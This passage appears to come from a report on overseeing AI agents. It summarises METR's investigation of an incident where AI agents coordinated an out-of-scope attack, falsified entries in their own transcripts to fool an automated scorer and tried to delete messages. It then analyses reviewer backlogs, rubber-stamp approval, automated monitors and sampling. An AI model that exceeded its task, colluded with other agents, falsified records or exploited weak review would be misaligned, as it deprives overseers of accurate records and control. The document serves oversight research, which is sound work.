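METR at first had about 80 transcripts, and soon about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether this set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

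OpenAI then provided many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of another six, leaving one unexplained. Without this comparison, METR might have drawn its conclusions from transcripts that left out most of the attack.

But the test used only messages from the board, so it couldn't show whether the transcripts were missing agents that helped with the attack but never used the board. OpenAI found the additional transcripts by searching for the board's address, which would leave out such agents. The earlier set of about 285 might include some of them, since OpenAI had chosen it by looking for signs of the break-in. METR did find some agents communicating elsewhere, and it judged that this was a small share of the total.

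The table sorts METR's main results into the five parts of an audit finding.

| Part | What METR established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The order of the main events, and roughly how many agents took part | Why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July |
| Context | Which messages and assignments led agents to join in | The exact time of most actions, and activity missing from many transcripts |
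| Compliance | The task limited agents to one approach, and agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | Whether some agents took other agents' messages for legitimate instructions |
| Responsible party | About 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model, and a few agents coordinated many others | How training produced this behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate |
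| Integrity | Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts | Whether subtler falsifications escaped notice |

The falsified entries are the most serious problem for anyone who relies on such transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of at least one of its own actions. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment, but METR acknowledges that a fully successful falsification might leave nothing to find. Signing the finished transcripts wouldn't have helped, since the false entries were already in them.

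The message board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by 19 July agents had gained enough access to make editing it feasible. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and considers it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated the other times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When it tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. The records therefore support the broad sequence of events well, but may not support claims about which of two agents did something first.

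METR had AI agents do most of the reading because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR caught several errors in their work, expects that others remain, and can't rule out that the model misled it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or later break-ins to its systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

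OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company reconstructed the events itself and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings. METR's work informed the report, and METR drew on OpenAI's data, so agreement between OpenAI and METR is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

METR's report identifies who took part and who coordinated, but it doesn't establish whether the attack would have happened without any one of the agents. To answer that with Du and Chen's proposed method, someone would have to rerun the events with that agent's messages removed. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted access to it, so METR couldn't ask it any questions.

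## Can reviewers keep up with the records?

Suppose the accounting firm's gate writes 120 records a day that somebody ought to read, and its reviewers can read 100. Romanchuk and Bondar model the backlog of unread records like this:

```
B(t+1) = max(0, B(t) + A(t) − R)
```

B(t) is the backlog on day t, A(t) is the number of records that arrive that day, and R is the number the reviewers can read in a day. The firm's backlog grows by 20 records a day and reaches 600 after 30 days. If the reviewers read the oldest records first, they will need six days to reach a record written on day 30, and the lawyer would have had the payroll list for most of a week by then.

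### Growth in power and growth in capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar's main text has a different condition, H-1, which they offer as design guidance and not as one of their laws:

```
ΔX_risk(t) ≤ k · ΔObsCap(t)
```

X_risk is the estimated risk-weighted activity that the agents could produce, ObsCap is the capacity to review, Δ is the change from one step to the next, and k converts between the units. Under H-1, the agents' power may grow no faster than the capacity to review it.

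The backlog formula comes from their Appendix D, which instead requires average arrivals to be no higher than R. It estimates arrivals as:

```
A(t) = α · max(0, ΔX_risk(t)) + β · C_high(t)
```

C_high is the number of high-risk outside actions, and α and β set how much review work each source creates.

These conditions can give different results. If the firm's capacity stays at 100 records a day, ΔObsCap is zero and H-1 forbids any expansion. Under Appendix D, a firm whose high-risk emails produce 60 records a day could keep adding tools and permissions as long as these add no more than 40 records a day in total. Conversely, a firm that receives 120 records a day and has a capacity of 100 satisfies H-1 as soon as it stops expanding, because both sides of the condition are then zero, but its backlog still grows by 20 records a day.

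Appendix D's test is easier to defend, because a backlog depends on both how much work arrives and how much the reviewers can do. But reviewers can keep up with steady expansion only if each new power needs review just once. Some of the payments made through a new payment connector, for example, will need review too. If each week's new tools permanently add two high-risk actions a day, the 40 spare reviews will be used up within 20 weeks. H-1 is a reasonable warning about the long run, but a poor test of whether reviewers are keeping up now.

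*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also counts the time each item takes and calculates when the total first exceeds capacity. By its definitions, a firm that starts with twice the capacity it needs will run out in about 14 months if its review load doubles and its capacity grows by 10% each year.

Appendix D also allows average arrivals to equal capacity, which works only if arrivals never vary. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 records a day, and either 80 or 120 arrive with equal probability. Extra records from a busy day carry over, but if reviewers clear the queue on a quiet day, their spare time is lost. The expected backlog is about 150 records after 100 days and 310 after 400, and it keeps growing. Romanchuk and Bondar correctly call their condition necessary, but it isn't sufficient.

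Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, require the average load to be strictly below capacity. For records that arrive at random, their formula for the average wait is:

```
wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time
```

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary. If a review takes five minutes on average and c² is 1, a record waits 20 minutes when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, 95 minutes at 95%, and more than eight hours at 99%. A firm that wants prompt reviews has to pay for some idle time.

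### When approval becomes a formality

A firm whose reviewers are overloaded may never see a backlog, because they can clear the queue by reading less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, doing so is rational. A reviewer skips any AI output whose estimated risk of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises as the queue gets longer. In one example, a shift towards riskier work raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers checked less even though there were more errors to find.

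*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that approval stops working as a check when agents produce decisions much faster than a person can verify them. To verify a decision, the person has to understand what it does and how it could go wrong. If G, the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, exceeds H, the rate at which a person can verify them, by a large enough factor (τ), the reviewer no longer has time for this and relies on substitutes, such as a message that all automated checks passed. The paper calls this *ritual review*.

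A *responsibility vacuum* exists for a decision D if D took effect and nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it:

```
ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))
```

Suppose Okafor has to approve 400 emails in an eight-hour day. That allows 72 seconds for each, including its attachments. The record would look just as good if Okafor never opened the attachments. After the leak, Okafor could blame the gate's label, and whoever runs the gate could blame the software that supplied the label.

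Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks can make the problem worse, because the checks give reviewers more signals to rely on but no more time to read.

The argument concerns software releases and rests on reasoning, not measurement. It includes no estimate of τ, only the claim that some such threshold must exist. It is hard to deny that a person with limited hours will eventually fall behind, but the argument gives less reason to expect a sudden collapse rather than a gradual decline. The vacuum also depends on the stated condition that the organisation values speed over careful checking. If the gate holds every email until Okafor has read it properly, the agents wait and no vacuum arises.

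### How people review at volume

Most of the recent measurements concern people approving actions in advance, so they are indirect evidence about auditors who read records later. The largest comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, and involved 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each tester saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

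An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than Okafor would have. The study is still good evidence that having a person approve commands may add very little protection.

People make better approval decisions when they see more information, but they also take longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file awaiting approval contains raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

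| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance, but the increase in review time is clearer. At the median speeds, a reviewer could make about 220 decisions an hour with the short description but only about 110 with the best screen. A firm that improves its screens may therefore halve R in the backlog formula, and its reviewers would still approve nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

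Reviewers may not notice how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed defects because they ran only generic checks, yet they were confident. Others stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

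### Choosing which records to read

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. When the load exceeds that maximum, the firm has to slow its agents, pause some of them or add reviewers. It also recommends inserting known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would give the firm an estimate of H.

A firm can then rank its records by risk and read the riskiest first. This takes little effort and moves the harmless changes that the broad definition of structural expansion puts in the queue behind the riskier ones. But the ranking depends on the quality of its inputs. The payroll list was labeled "year-end paper" and was going to the client's own lawyer, so its record would probably have ranked near the bottom.

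Random sampling doesn't depend on labels. If reviewers read each record with probability p, and k records contain a violation, their chance of reading at least one of those k records is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses this formula. Suppose one record in 1,000 contains a violation and reviewers read 5% of the records.

| Records | Violations | Chance of reading at least one | Chance of catching one if reviewers recognise half |
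|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99.4% | 92% |

Sampling is therefore likely to detect a widespread fault but unlikely to find a single leak. Even in the last row, reviewers never open about 95 of the 100 records with violations, and one of those unopened records may involve the people on the payroll list.

Finding no violations in a sample is also weak evidence that they are rare, unless the sample is large. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that people who recognise 80% of violations must read about 75 transcripts without finding any before they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. By the same calculation, they must read about 3,750 records to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. That would take the firm's reviewers more than seven weeks if they worked five days a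 week and did nothing else.

There is no common rule for how much reviewers should check. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (2026) surveyed people who assess the cybersecurity of US defence contractors about what share of accounts or systems they would check. Their answers ranged from 1–3% to nearly all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests choosing some audits by risk and some at random, so that auditors can also follow trends. The same approach seems sensible for witness records.

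### Automated reviewers

Software can read every record, and in Anthropic's study it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Adding those people as a second check would have helped little, because they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed.

In an earlier test on real agent actions, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond the agent's instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check examines only what the filter flags. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. An approval tied to the action's exact arguments would give such a reviewer firmer evidence of what the user had agreed to. Anthropic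 doesn't recommend the tool as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge erred in the same places.

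Agreement among such reviewers is weak evidence that a record is fine. Giving one of them different information, such as the attachment itself instead of its label, would probably help more than adding a tenth model.

Automated review can also reduce harm without filling the responsibility vacuum. If software approves the email and nobody at the firm understands why, the firm still needs somebody to answer for the decision. Romanchuk and Bondar describe an option in which the organisation openly gives the system authority and is liable as a whole, but they note that the law for this is largely undeveloped.

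### Fewer decisions to review

Another option is to make one person responsible for a batch of actions. Okafor could approve a list of 30 emails, with their recipients and attachments, and answer for the whole list. People may take such decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the gap doesn't measure how well they notice danger. A careless approval can also do more harm when actions are batched, because it can release 30 emails at once.

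The firm could instead reduce what the agent may do. If the agent can't attach files from the payroll folder, nobody has to review whether it should have. But a person then has to handle legitimate requests for those files, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules.

Standing rules save reviewers work only if they decide cases without asking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds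 of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, a company that narrows an agent's permissions for protection should probably prohibit some actions outright rather than leave most cases to a tired approver.

### Who may read the records

Reviewers also need access to the underlying material, and Romanchuk and Bondar count that access as part of capacity. An outsider who can't open the attachments therefore can't verify the decision, however much time they have. Hashes alone wouldn't show that one of the four files lists salaries.

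The firm has good reason to keep the records confidential, but if only it can read them, it also decides how many to read, which ones, and whether to tell anyone what it finds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the public mostly hears about dramatic failures, while companies discover subtler ones internally and have reputational reasons to keep quiet. Other firms can't learn from failures they never hear about, and outsiders can't tell whether a firm reports few leaks because its controls are good or because it reads few of its records.

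Privacy also limits what operators can study. When Anthropic compared harm in real sessions with and without its automated reviewer, it used only accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data, and users of those accounts may differ from other users.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* proposes revealing only a random sample of a firm's records. The firm first commits to its full set of records, and then a random procedure that no single party controls picks the ones it must reveal. An auditor can count a refusal to reveal a selected record as a failure. If 10% of the records are selected, the chance of catching at least one of 50 bad records is above 99%, but if there is only one bad record, the chance of catching it is 10%. Revealing more records raises these chances but exposes more clients.

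Even then, the auditor may not recognise a payroll list from its label and file name, but the people on the list would recognise it at once. The firm could therefore help them more by telling them which files about them it has sent, and to whom, than by giving the auditor another thousand records.
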